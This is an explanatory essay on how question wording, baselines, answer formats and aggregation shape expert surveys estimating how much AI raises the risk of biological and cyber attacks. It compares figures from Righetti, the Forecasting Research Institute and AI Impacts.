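# How survey design shapes expert estimates of AI's help to biological and cyber attacks

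## What are experts asked when they are asked about AI uplift?

AI uplift is how much access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system increases an attacker's success, reach or harm. Much policy now relies on this idea. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the danger thresholds published by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and all three companies' biological thresholds depend on how much a system would help someone make or use a weapon. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) points out that the European Union's AI Act and California's law SB 53 push developers to assess such risks but leave the method largely open.

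Nobody can look up how much AI helps attackers, so researchers ask panels of biologists, security specialists and forecasters to estimate it. Answers within a single survey can differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Some of that spread reflects real disagreement about the world, and some may come from the questionnaire. Telling the two apart requires knowing what the experts were estimating.

### Uplift and its baseline

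Suppose that 2 of every 100 would-be attackers would succeed with textbooks and a search engine, and that 6 of every 100 would succeed if they also had an AI system. The baseline, which is the estimated risk or success rate without the AI capability, is 2%. The uplift can be correctly described as either a ratio of 3 or a difference of 4 percentage points.

Uplift can be measured in percentage points or as a ratio, and the two measures can rank groups in opposite orders. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) estimates what share of people could make a virus in a laboratory, with and without an AI system able to coach them. With AI, the estimated share rises from about 20% to about 40% among people with a doctorate in laboratory biology, and from about 1% to about 11% among people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The doctorate group gains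 more in percentage points (20 against 10), but the bachelor's group gains more as a ratio (elevenfold against twofold). Two experts who shared these beliefs could therefore give contradictory answers to "who gets more uplift?" if they used different measures.

Published figures express uplift both as ratios and as differences. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, reports that novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Righetti's capability threshold is an increase of ten percentage points in the share of people with bachelor's degrees who can do the laboratory work. Converting between the two forms requires the baseline.

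The baseline for measuring uplift also varies. OpenAI's threshold compares a novice who has the AI system with one who has the tools of 2021. Zhang's comparison group had the internet. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, use attackers who get negligible benefit from AI as the baseline. An expert who reads only "compared with no AI" has to choose one of these baselines and may not say which.

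Definitions of "uplift" also vary. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) reports that RAND, the American research institute, means any gain in human performance from AI access, the UK's AI Safety Institute means help to bad actors with harmful tasks, and OpenAI, which rarely uses the term, means the improvement of one model version over another. A recent review, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), defines capability uplift without reference to attackers, as the ability of AI systems to do complex research faster and with less human expertise.

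### Why researchers ask experts

Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining numerical judgments from experts where data are missing. Data are missing here because attacks on the scale people fear are very rare or have never happened. An insurer can check a model of flood risk against flood records, but Jackson and colleagues note that no such check exists for catastrophic AI risks, and that waiting for the events that would provide one defeats the purpose of estimating the risk.

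The many existing tests of AI systems measure skill. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test tasks, shows whether a capability exists, but Jackson and colleagues consider it a poor guide to how likely anyone is to use that capability or how much damage would follow. Benchmarks are an especially poor guide in biology. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) distinguishes knowledge-based uplift, where an AI system helps someone describe a plan, from practical uplift, where it helps an unskilled person do the laboratory work. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) adds that even laboratory evaluations may miss much of what real weapons development involves.

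Experts therefore supply what a risk estimate needs but researchers cannot measure. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that this partly compensates for weak evaluations, and that relying on it heavily shifts the uncertainty onto subjective judgment. They also observe that experts struggle to give informed answers without some prior data to calibrate on. Panel members have often read the same test results and are guessing what they imply, so their estimates are not an independent check on those results.

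### From a test score to a yearly risk

Between a test score and a death toll there are several links. The score indicates what the AI system can do. Next comes what a person could achieve with the system's help, against real obstacles. Last comes the yearly risk, which also depends on how many people try and how bad a success would be. Anterola and colleagues write this end of the chain as

$$\text{Risk} = N \times P_{\text{success}} \times H$$

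where *N* is the number of attempts per year, *P*<sub>success</sub> the probability that an attempt succeeds, and *H* the expected harm from a success.

AI can change every term. Suppose the attackers above, whose chance of success rises from 2% to 6%, make 100 attempts a year, with 50 victims per success. Expected victims rise from 100 to 300 a year. If AI also leads twice as many people to try, the number rises to 600. The same expert would then report a threefold uplift if asked about the chance of success and a sixfold uplift if asked about yearly harm.

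Righetti's model shows the same thing with estimates instead of invented numbers. He multiplies six quantities: how many people have a given level of training, what share could do the laboratory work, what share the authorities would still catch or stop, what share would attempt an attack in a given year, how often an attack would grow into an epidemic, and how many people would then die. His AI scenario raises the share who could do the laboratory work elevenfold in one group and twofold in another. It also doubles the share of people outside the most expert group who would attempt an attack. The yearly probability of an epidemic started by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1.0%, roughly a sevenfold increase.

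Survey designers can ask about any part of this chain. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, ask about a short stretch near the beginning. Their experts assume that a certain benchmark task is the hardest an AI system can solve more than nine times in ten, then estimate, for instance, how likely a criminal group with full access to the system would be to develop a particular kind of malicious software. This is a conditional forecast, an estimate made on the assumption that a stated event has happened. The survey of biological risk in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025) also uses conditional forecasts, but goes directly from a test score to the yearly risk of an epidemic. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked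 about the end of the chain, having 272 experts divide probability among different severities of harm during the next five years, under two scenarios.

When a survey asks how AI would affect a distant outcome without asking about the steps in between, each expert has to make their own assumptions about those steps. Two experts who disagree only about the number of willing attackers will then give different final estimates and appear to disagree about AI.

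### How to measure a spread

A panel of nine experts might estimate the yearly probability of some attack at 0.01%, 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 3% and 10%. The median is the middle answer, 0.3%. The lower quartile, or 25th percentile, marks off the lowest quarter of the answers and is 0.1%. The upper quartile, or 75th percentile, marks off the highest quarter and is 1%. The interquartile range is the distance between the two quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. It is useful because extreme answers don't affect it, whereas the single answer of 10% raises the average of these nine to about 1.7%, higher than seven of them.

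By subtraction the interquartile range here is 0.9 percentage points, which sounds like near-agreement. It is also a factor of ten. For small probabilities the factor is usually the more informative figure, because expected harm grows in proportion to the probability: at 1% a year a government should expect ten times as many deaths as at 0.1%. Between 50% and 50.9% there are also 0.9 points, and no sensible policy would depend on them. Subtraction has the further defect of hiding the low end. If the lower quartile fell from 0.1% to 0.01%, the interquartile range would barely move, from 0.9 to 0.99 points, though the disagreement had grown from tenfold to a hundredfold. (Factors have a weakness of their own, which is that they break down when somebody answers zero.)

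### Four spreads that look alike

A range of numbers in a report on AI uplift may describe one expert's uncertainty, or differences within a panel, between groups, or between studies.

An expert's own uncertainty is the width of the interval they give. For example, Righetti's estimate of about 1.0% a year has a 90% range from 0.15% to 13%, a factor of more than 80. Murray and colleagues collect the same kind of information by asking each expert for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies within that range.

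Reports mislead most easily about differences within a panel, which are the distances between different people's best guesses. For Righetti's report, six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (generalists chosen for their record of accurate forecasts in past tournaments) reviewed his model and gave their own figures. Each reviewer gave a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile, and Righetti reports the median of each. For the AI scenario, those medians are 0.1%, 0.6% and 3.3% a year. The range from 0.1% to 3.3% shows how unsure a typical reviewer was, but a hasty reader will take it for the disagreement among the eleven. Their best guesses could have been nearly identical or scattered widely around 0.6% and still produced the same range.

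If two experts' best guesses differ by a factor of 100, at least one of them is wrong by a factor of ten or more. A single expert who gives a range that wide need not be wrong, because the range says how far the evidence leaves the question unsettled.

Comparisons between groups use summary statistics, such as the median estimates of biosecurity experts and superforecasters. Two groups can have the same median even if the members of each disagree widely, so a small gap between groups is not evidence of consensus.

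Differences between studies are the hardest to interpret because the studies often cover different events. Righetti estimated the risk from lone attackers and very small groups, while the Forecasting Research Institute asked about any human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. An expert should give different estimates for these two risks, even if their views stay the same.

### What the experts have to go on

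Biologists and security specialists have different evidence to draw on, and Anterola and colleagues call the difference "one of kind, not degree". A cyber panel can consult databases of software vulnerabilities, reports of breaches, and results from "cyber ranges", which are practice networks where researchers count how many steps of an attack an AI system completes. For biology, Anterola and colleagues put the base rate of successful sophisticated attacks in the modern era at effectively zero. Attempts, success rates and casualties are all hypothetical, so experts must estimate how an imaginary attacker would have fared, and no one can later use records of real attacks to correct their estimates.

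Murray and colleagues note that the lack of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but this bound is loose. If the risk were 1% a year, the chance of thirty years in a row without an attack would be about 74%. If it were 0.01% a year, the chance would be 99.7%. Thirty years without an attack would be unsurprising under either estimate, even though the two differ by a factor of a hundred.

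In cyber, by contrast, a knowledgeable person can spot a bad baseline. Murray and colleagues tested this by giving one of their reviewers false baselines, with false reasons for them, for three of the twelve probabilities he had to estimate. He objected to all three. The test covered only one reviewer and three numbers, but a biologist would probably have had nothing to check a false attack rate against.

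Still, the cyber records are worse than the contrast suggests. Anterola and colleagues take global damage from cybercrime to be about \$500 billion a year, with a 90% interval from \$100 billion to \$1 trillion, while complaints to the FBI in 2024 added up to \$16.6 billion. The global estimate is about thirty times larger, largely because it also includes unreported losses and money spent on defence. Most of the other inputs to their cyber model are their own illustrative assumptions. Jackson and colleagues add that the common vulnerability databases do not usually record whether AI played a part, which is a harder problem to deal with, and that attacks without AI become harder to observe as attackers adopt it in unobtrusive ways. The records therefore help most with estimating the baseline. Security specialists estimating the uplift are also reasoning about conditions that nobody has measured.

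With evidence this thin, many of the survey designers' choices could affect the estimates. The designers word the question and decide whether experts answer in percentages, odds or ready-made ranges. They choose who sits on the panel and which figures the experts see beforehand. They also decide whether to break the question into steps, and whether experts answer anonymously and see one another's estimates between rounds, as in the Delphi method. Finally, they choose how to combine the answers.

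## How does the wording of the question change the answer?

Experts can only disagree about the probability of an event if they have the same event in mind. Righetti's question and the Forecasting Research Institute's cover different events, so a difference between an expert's answers to them isn't a framing effect. A framing effect occurs when people answer logically equivalent versions of a question differently.

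Wording can make estimates vary between studies or within a single panel. If the survey designers specify a detail, such as the number of deaths, the whole panel answers for that number, and the result differs from those of studies that chose another number. If the designers leave the detail open, each expert makes their own assumption about it, and the estimates differ within the panel.

### The 2025 biorisk survey

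The Forecasting Research Institute describes its 2025 survey as the largest study yet of expert views on how language models might enable the use of biological weapons. The institute surveyed 46 experts and 22 superforecasters between December 2024 and February 2025, according to an article carried by Wish Pittsburgh. The experts included faculty from leading molecular biology laboratories, people who had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and think-tank researchers. Of the experts, 59% claimed expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, 24% in biosecurity only and 17% in laboratory biology only. According to a forum post, *We don’t know how concerned experts are about engineered pandemics*, the institute invited about 1,500 experts, told them to expect 5 to 15 hours of work, and got 46 completed responses.

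Each participant estimated the probability that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, both unconditionally and in thirteen scenarios where language models had reached a stated capability. The median expert's estimate was 0.3% unconditionally and 1.5% if AI matched the best team of experts on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about troubleshooting virology experiments. Some of the other capabilities raised the estimate by a similar amount, and the superforecasters' results were close to the experts'.

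The institute also asked about safeguards. Participants assumed that AI had enabled either 10% or 50% of non-experts to make live influenza virus. For the 50% case, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. Participants then assumed three safeguards: governments required developers to keep the most advanced models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) private, the models had protection against "jailbreaks" (prompts that get around a model's refusals), and major economies made sellers of synthetic DNA screen customers and orders. With these safeguards, the median fell to 0.4%.

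The fall to 0.4% therefore starts from 1.25%. The abstract of the full study, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, mentions 1.5% but not 1.25%, which will lead many readers to think that safeguards lowered the 1.5% figure.

The two higher figures are also in a surprising order. The median expert gave a higher risk if an AI system did well on a written test than if half of all non-experts could make a live virus, even though the second seems far more alarming. The gap is small and may be noise. Or experts may have taken each condition as a sign that AI had become very capable in general, and paid less attention to what the condition literally said. If so, the exact wording of the thirteen scenarios affected the answers less than the designers intended.

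Participants also forecast when AI would reach these capabilities. Most experts expected this between 2030 and 2040, and the median respondent placed the virology-test milestone after 2030. The institute then tested current models with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and found that OpenAI's o3 had matched a group of top virologists by April 2025, about two months after the survey closed. The institute charted forecasts of when AI would "outperform" the best of five teams, but announced that o3 can "match" such a group. This small difference in wording hardly matters when the forecast missed by five years or more, but it could have decided whether the experts were wrong if the result had been closer.

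Journalists can change the wording again when they report a survey's results. The article in Wish Pittsburgh attributes the 0.3% to the "average" respondent and describes it as the risk of a human-caused pandemic "in any given year". The institute had reported it as the median estimate, which can be far lower than the average, of the risk that an epidemic would cause more than a stated number of deaths in 2028.

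### A baseline with some AI in it

The institute calls 0.3% the baseline, but one of its charts labels the same quantity "unconditionally". An unconditional forecast for 2028 has to include the possibility that AI reaches the capability. For anyone who thinks the capability is dangerous, that forecast is therefore higher than a baseline that assumes AI lacks it.

The size of the difference depends on how likely the expert thought the capability was. Write *E* for the epidemic, *C* for the condition that AI matches the virologists, and *p* for the probability of *C*. Then

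$$P(E) = p \times P(E \mid C) + (1-p) \times P(E \mid \text{not } C)$$

An expert who holds both medians puts *P*(*E*) at 0.3% and *P*(*E* | *C*) at 1.5%. If this expert gave the condition a 10% chance, the risk without the capability would be about 0.17%, and the uplift would be ninefold rather than the fivefold found by comparing the two published numbers. At a 20% chance, the risk without the capability would have to be zero, and above 20% the two answers contradict each other.

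An expert who thought the milestone was years away could give both numbers without contradiction. The two medians may also come from different experts, so they don't prove that anyone was inconsistent. An expert who took "baseline" to mean "if AI stays as it is today" was estimating a different quantity, but could also have answered 0.3%.

The condition also has a date, which the Forecasting Research Institute words in two ways. Its online chart shows the risk in 2028 "if the evaluation were performed in the first quarter of 2026". *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute's short memo on the survey, uses the caption "if certain evaluation results were achieved" in that quarter. The memo's wording is surely the intended one, since performing a test does not itself change the risk.

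Someone who expected the milestone after 2030 would be surprised by a pass in early 2026, and would have reason to think AI was advancing faster than expected in other ways too. Some of the rise from 0.3% to 1.5% may reflect those other advances. To keep respondents from imagining a much broader leap, Righetti specifies in his own scenario that the AI system has several advantages over 2023 models but could not replace a top machine-learning engineer.

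### What a question has to fix

A question about biological risk has to specify how much harm counts, whether accidents count, who the attackers are, what period it covers, which AI system the attackers have, and whether its safeguards are on. Each of these choices can change an expert's answer, some by a few per cent and some by a factor of ten.

How much a change in the harm threshold affects the answer depends on where the threshold is set. Righetti defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 excess deaths within three years from a disease that spreads between people, which includes the swine flu of 2009 and excludes the anthrax letters of 2001. He expects an engineered epidemic, once it takes off, to kill about 2.5 million people, with a 90% range from 100,000 to 10 million. About 95% of the epidemics he has in mind would therefore also meet the institute's threshold of 100,000, so switching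 to it should barely change his answer. Switching to a much lower threshold would change his answer completely. By a count he cites, biological terrorism killed nine people in total between 1970 and 2019, so the historical record can inform an estimate for "biological attacks" of any size, but it contains no attacks with 10,000 deaths.

Setting a very high threshold for harm also affects the estimates. The forum post reports that in an earlier survey by the institute, twelve graduate students with backgrounds in synthetic biology put the chance of a catastrophic engineered pandemic by 2100 at 1.15%. A constant risk of 0.3% a year would add up to about 20% by 2100. The word "catastrophic" presumably accounts for much of this gap, though the two panels also differed. The students later revised their estimates to 0.8% for a catastrophe and 1% for human extinction. One person could not consistently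 hold both estimates, because extinction is a catastrophe and so cannot be more likely than one. A group's summary figures can show this inconsistency even if every member's answers are consistent, but it is a reason to ask about nested events together.

Whether the question counts accidents can affect the answer more than the threshold does. "Human-caused" includes a laboratory leak, while "attack" excludes it. The wider term also makes the answer depend on disputed past events. An expert who believes COVID-19 began with a laboratory accident can count one human-caused epidemic with millions of deaths in the last fifty years, which suggests a rate of about 2% a year. Another expert could agree about terrorism and AI but believe the virus had a natural origin, and their answers could differ by a factor of seven or more.

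Including accidents in the question also lowers the uplift that experts report. Suppose an expert's estimate of 0.3% consists of 0.2% for accidents and 0.1% for attacks, and the expert thinks AI would multiply attacks tenfold without affecting accidents. The total rises to 1.2%, so the expert reports a fourfold increase. The same expert would report a tenfold increase if asked only about attacks.

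Asking about a more capable attacker can raise the baseline estimate and lower the estimated uplift. Righetti limits his question to "lone wolves", meaning one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organisation. This excludes Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult, because more than five of its members worked on its weapons. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI has the most room to improve their chances. An expert might give a well-funded state programme a much higher chance of success but almost no uplift.

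If the annual risk is constant, converting an estimate from one period to another is simple arithmetic. For example, 0.3% a year is about 3% over a decade. But experts may expect the risk to change, particularly if they expect AI to improve, so nobody can convert an estimate for 2028 into one for "any given year" without knowing how the expert assumed the risk would change from year to year.

The phrase "an AI system" doesn't specify which AI is meant or what it is compared with. The evaluation in Righetti's scenario is an imagined trial with 100 participants who have undergraduate degrees in science or engineering, three months and a budget of \$100,000. All of them have the internet. One group also has AI roughly as good as the best models of 2023, and the other has the best systems available in early 2026, in versions that answer risky questions without refusing. Because both groups have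 some AI, an expert who imagines a comparison with no AI should expect a larger uplift. Estimates also depend on the kind of evidence the question describes. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a future laboratory trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak, whereas the median expert in the 2025 survey associated a written test result with a fivefold rise.

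Safeguards are probably the easiest detail to leave out of a question by accident. In the 2025 survey, the estimated risk was 1.25% without them and 0.4% with them. Since the baseline was 0.3%, safeguards removed about nine-tenths of the added risk. If a question only mentions "access to AI", one expert may reasonably picture the product a company sells, with its refusals, and another may just as reasonably picture a copy without them.

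The effects of these factors multiply. If assumptions about safeguards change an answer threefold, asking about a decade instead of a year changes it tenfold, and counting every kind of attacker doubles it, two people with identical beliefs could give estimates that differ by a factor of sixty. Most surveys state the period, so a gap that large is more likely between studies than within a panel. Within a panel, differences are more likely to come from assumptions about safeguards, the comparison tools and what counts as human-caused.

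### Three figures side by side

Three estimates of today's risk, or something close to it, appear to conflict: 0.3% from the institute's experts, 0.15% from Righetti, and 0.1% from the eleven people who reviewed his model.

| | 0.3% a year | 0.15% a year | 0.1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the figure | Median of 46 experts | The model's author | Median of 11 reviewers |
| Deaths | More than 100,000 | More than 10,000 | More than 10,000 |
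| Cause | Any human cause | Deliberate attack | Deliberate attack |
| Attacker | Anyone | One to five people acting alone | One to five people acting alone |
| AI | Whatever exists in 2028 | No further progress | No further progress |

The institute's figure is 0.3% and Righetti's is 0.15%. The institute's higher death threshold should make its figure slightly lower. Based on Righetti's range for deaths, using that threshold would lower his 0.15% to about 0.14%. Every other difference in the table should make the institute's figure higher, because it includes accidents, organised groups and states. Righetti speculates that accidents explain part of the gap. If these other causes are together about as likely as lone attackers, the two figures agree.

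But there is also the AI that the experts expected by 2028. On the earlier assumption that an expert gave the virology milestone a 10% chance, the institute's 0.3% contains only about 0.17% of risk without that capability. Take away 0.14% for lone attackers and just 0.03% remains for every laboratory accident, state programme and terrorist group in the world. Many experts would find that too low. Anyone who does, and who accepts the other numbers, has to think lone attackers less likely than Righetti does. The definitions more than account for the gap, so the two figures could conceal a disagreement in the opposite direction from the one they seem to show. (The 10% is an assumption, and a smaller chance would leave more room for the other causes.)

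The gap between Righetti's 0.15% and the reviewers' median of 0.1% can't come from the stated definitions, because the reviewers used Righetti's. The remaining difference of opinion is slight, and too small to support a theory. The six subject-matter experts among the reviewers had a median of 0.2%, above Righetti's figure, so at least three of the five superforecasters must have answered 0.1% or less for the median of all eleven to be 0.1%. An online summary of the report even gives Righetti's own estimate as 0.1%, rising to 0.6% with AI, while the full report gives 0.15% and about 1%.

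The studies' estimates are closer on the effect of AI than on the starting level. In the scenario from the institute's survey that Righetti considers closest to his own, he reads the participants' estimates as rising from 0.3% to about 2%. That is about a sevenfold increase, similar to the one in his model. The increases would be similar if the two questions covered different sets of attackers but AI helped each set to a similar degree. However, the institute's question also included accidents, which AI might hardly affect, and this should have lowered its ratio.

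The individual reviewers' estimates differed much more than these medians. All eleven had the same carefully stated definitions and the same draft report, yet for several of the model's inputs, some of their 5th-to-95th percentile ranges don't overlap. Righetti attributes this to real disagreement among biosecurity specialists, which probably explains most of it.

### One question, several readings

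Respondents can interpret even a carefully worded question in different ways. One input to Righetti's model is the chance that releasing a successfully made virus leads to at least 10,000 deaths. He estimates this chance at about 20%. When he asked a panel whether a released pathogen would spread, the answers formed two separate clusters. He found that some respondents had read the question differently from others.

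It's easy to see how this could happen. For the virus to cause an epidemic, a strain capable of it has to exist and be identifiable, the attacker has to choose that strain, and the outbreak has to escape quarantines and other countermeasures. Suppose an expert gives these steps chances of 50%, 50% and 80%. The answer to the whole question is 20%. If the expert instead assumes that "a pathogen" already means one known to cause epidemics, only the last step is left and the answer is 80%. (These numbers are invented, and the respondents' actual misreading may have been another one.)

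The median is unreliable when respondents interpret a question in two ways and their answers form two clusters. If six people answer 20% and five answer 80%, the median is 20%, but it jumps to 80% if one person in the first group switches to the other interpretation. The interquartile range has a similar problem, because it would then measure the distance between the two interpretations.

In the same project, Righetti studied motivation by asking biosecurity experts and superforecasters from the institute's study how often people with various levels of training would try to start an epidemic. By his summary, forecasts for people with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering ranged from 0.01 to 100 attempts per million people a year, a factor of 10,000. His model has about 20 million such people, so the range runs from one attempt every five years to 2,000 every year. For comparison,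 the American homicide rate is 50 to 80 per million a year.

Righetti considers some of these forecasts unreasonably high and suspects that the respondents misinterpreted the question. That seems plausible, since a respondent might, for instance, have estimated the rate among people who were already violent extremists. But he inferred the misreading from the size of the answers, which is dangerous if done freely because it lets the person running a survey dismiss the experts who disagree with him most. Righetti, however, kept the results and treated them as an upper bound.

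In a third example, the survey question left out a condition that Righetti needed. He wanted to know how many people who could already do the laboratory work would also overcome the practical obstacles outside the laboratory, but the survey question covered anyone with a bachelor's degree in science or engineering. The median expert thought that about 10% of this broader group might overcome one important obstacle if the law did not require companies to screen orders. Righetti used this figure only as a lower bound, because people who had mastered the laboratory work would be more skilled and more determined than average. His own estimate was about 20% for novices in general and 50% for those who could already do the laboratory work.

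This question also drew a cluster of much higher answers, but the wording may have had little to do with it. Some of the experts in that cluster cited private "red-teaming" studies, in which testers try to defeat a defence to find its weaknesses, so they apparently had information that the others didn't. Experts who misunderstood the question could produce the same cluster on a chart, and the only way to tell the two groups apart is to read their written reasons.

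Those written reasons also show how a scenario can fail to add a new condition. Righetti's more severe scenario adds an AI system that can identify a virus with the potential to cause a pandemic. One reviewer left the forecast unchanged because they thought a virus already known to science met that description. Another saw no meaningful difference between this system and the laboratory coach in the previous scenario. Someone who looked only at the numbers would conclude that both reviewers doubted the danger of such an AI system, but their stated reasons were that the new scenario added little or nothing to the old one.

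### The Lugar survey

Experts made forecasts about these weapons long before language models existed. In 2005, US senator Richard Lugar published a survey of weapons experts. Righetti reports that they put the likelihood of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack in the next five years at 50%. Because those five years have passed, the survey is one of the few forecasts in this field that anyone can check.

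The figure combines four kinds of weapon, so quoting it for only one of them greatly exaggerates the risk. If the four were equally likely and independent, a combined 50% over five years would mean about 16% for each, or 3.4% a year. That is still more than ten times the 0.3% in the 2025 survey, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the 2025 question required an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths and a biological attack can be far smaller.

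Whether the forecast was right depends partly on what counts as an attack. Insurgents in Iraq used chlorine in a series of bombings in 2006 and 2007. If those count as chemical attacks, the event happened within two years. No terrorist has ever set off a nuclear weapon. The anthrax letters of 2001 account for five of the nine deaths from biological terrorism between 1970 and 2019, and no biological attack caused mass casualties in the five years after 2005.

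A forecast of 50% would have been too low under a looser standard. Righetti counts about eight publicly known incidents in the United States this century involving ricin, a poison from castor beans, or roughly 0.3 a year. At that rate, the chance of at least one in five years is nearly 80% from ricin in the United States alone. The rate also depends on whether plots that never became public are counted. Some specialists told him that more than ten people a year in the United States set out to use ricin, over thirty times the public figure, and that the public count is lower because the authorities don't have to report every plot they stop.

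## How do answer formats and figures shown beforehand pull estimates?

Even when experts agree on which event a question covers, they have to answer in the form the survey designers chose. The designers can name a year and ask how likely the event is by then, or name a probability and ask in which year the event becomes that likely. Someone with settled beliefs about how the probability rises over time would give consistent answers to both questions. Most people probably have no such beliefs and work out an answer only when asked.

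The measurements of this effect come from AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress. They show how far a format can shift well-informed people's estimates, but the size of the shift may differ for weapons experts.

### A probability or a year

AI Impacts, a research group that runs a repeated survey of AI researchers, calls the two formats "fixed-years" and "fixed-probabilities". *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the survey's third round, which 2,778 researchers answered in autumn 2023. Each respondent used one randomly assigned format throughout. In the fixed-years format, respondents gave the probability that AI would reach a milestone within set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In the fixed-probabilities format, they gave the number of years until the probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

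One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", meaning that unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The fixed-probabilities group gave this a 50% chance of happening within 17 years, and the fixed-years group gave it the same chance within 34 years. The fixed-probabilities format also produced earlier dates in the 2016 and 2022 rounds. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weighted the two equally to get their headline date of 2047, which was 24 years away at the time.

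The figures of 17 and 34 years come from curves that the researchers fitted to each person's three answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, went back to the answers as respondents had typed them, and the gap is there too. These are the medians, along with those for a second milestone, machines that can do every occupation:

| Question | Every task | Every occupation |
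|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 | 40 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 | 70 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% | 0% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% | 2% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% | – |
| Chance within 50 years | – | 10% |

For tasks, respondents who had to supply a year typically said there was a 50% chance that machines could do them within 20 years. Those who had to supply a probability typically gave 30% at 20 years and reached 50% only at 40 years. The gap is starker for the job of retail salesperson. The median respondent who supplied probabilities gave a 50% chance that machines could do the job by 2043, but only about 15% of those who supplied years put the 50% point later than that.

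It isn't clear why this happens. Perhaps a request for a date makes people take for granted that the event is coming, so they think only about how soon. Whatever the cause, it must outweigh an effect in the opposite direction. A respondent who suspects that the event will never happen can type a low percentage for every year, but has to invent a date for the 90% point. Some evidently invented very distant dates, since the average answer to the 90% question for the automation of every occupation was about a million years, against a median of 100.

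The effect is small compared with the disagreement among the researchers. If the yearly chance were constant, a 50% chance after 17 years would mean about 4% a year, and a 50% chance after 34 years would mean about 2%, a factor of two. Among people who all estimated the chance of high-level machine intelligence within 20 years, the 15th percentile was 4% and the 85th was 75%, a factor of nearly twenty. Such wide disagreement is not unusual. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of the experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem in mathematics by 2040, while another quarter gave 30%.

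A survey that uses one format for its whole panel also shifts everyone's answers in the same direction. The format then affects the level of the answers much more than their spread, which is a problem mainly when comparing two surveys. It is often unclear from a report which format the experts used. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives its median expert's forecast of a government restriction on the release of an AI system as 25% by 2028 and 75% by 2034. A reader would need to know whether the experts supplied the years or the percentages before comparing this with another panel's forecast.

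Questions about weapons usually fix the year and ask for the probability. An expert who thinks an epidemic has a 0.3% chance of happening each year should say about 35 years if asked instead when the cumulative chance reaches 10%. If the format shifted this expert's answer as much as it shifted the AI researchers' answers, the expert would say something more like 17 years, which implies 0.6% a year. The difference could also be smaller for events that seem remote. For the automation of every occupation, the fixed-probabilities group reached a 10% chance at 40 years and the fixed-years group at 50, which is only 25% longer. This comparison covers one milestone at one probability, but full automation is closer to the kind of event that biosecurity experts have to consider.

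AI Impacts has since run a fourth round. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news article, AI Impacts collected the answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. It analysed 1,580 respondents after removing people invited by mistake, and the combined date for high-level machine intelligence moved earlier, to 2042. Portfolio reports only the combined date, so it's unclear whether the gap between the formats has persisted. It probably has, since it appeared in all three earlier rounds and AI Impacts hardly changes its questions.

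### Tasks and occupations

AI Impacts found a much larger gap between its two descriptions of full automation, which it also assigned to respondents at random. In 2023, respondents put a 50% chance of machines being able to do every task at 2047, and every occupation at 2116, even though an occupation is more or less a set of tasks and machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Among people who gave probabilities for a date 20 years away, the medians were 30% for tasks and 2% for occupations. A fifteenfold difference like this would be serious in a survey of biological risk.

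Grace and colleagues are reluctant to call all of this a framing effect, because the two descriptions may not be equivalent. Respondents might picture occupations, but not tasks, as involving physical work. They might also consider whether employers would actually use the machines when answering the occupation question, although the instructions limited it to feasibility. Also, only the task question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

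The two groups had also just been thinking about different things. Before giving a date for all occupations, the group asked about occupations estimated when machines could do the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named an existing occupation that they expected to be among the last automated. Someone who has just thought of the hardest job to automate can hardly give a date for all jobs that is earlier than the date for that one. The group asked about tasks had no such preparation. This may be the most useful detail in the comparison for people who design weapons surveys, because warm-up questions are common and look harmless.

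The ratio between the two forecasts has changed little. Measured from the year of each survey, the occupation date was about 3.7 times as far away as the task date in 2022, 3.9 times in 2023 and 4.1 times in the December 2024 round, when the dates were 2098 and 2042. The gap in years nearly halved over those rounds, from 104 to 56, so a reader who looked only at the dates would think the two versions were converging. According to Portfolio, the researchers still can't say why the gap is so large.

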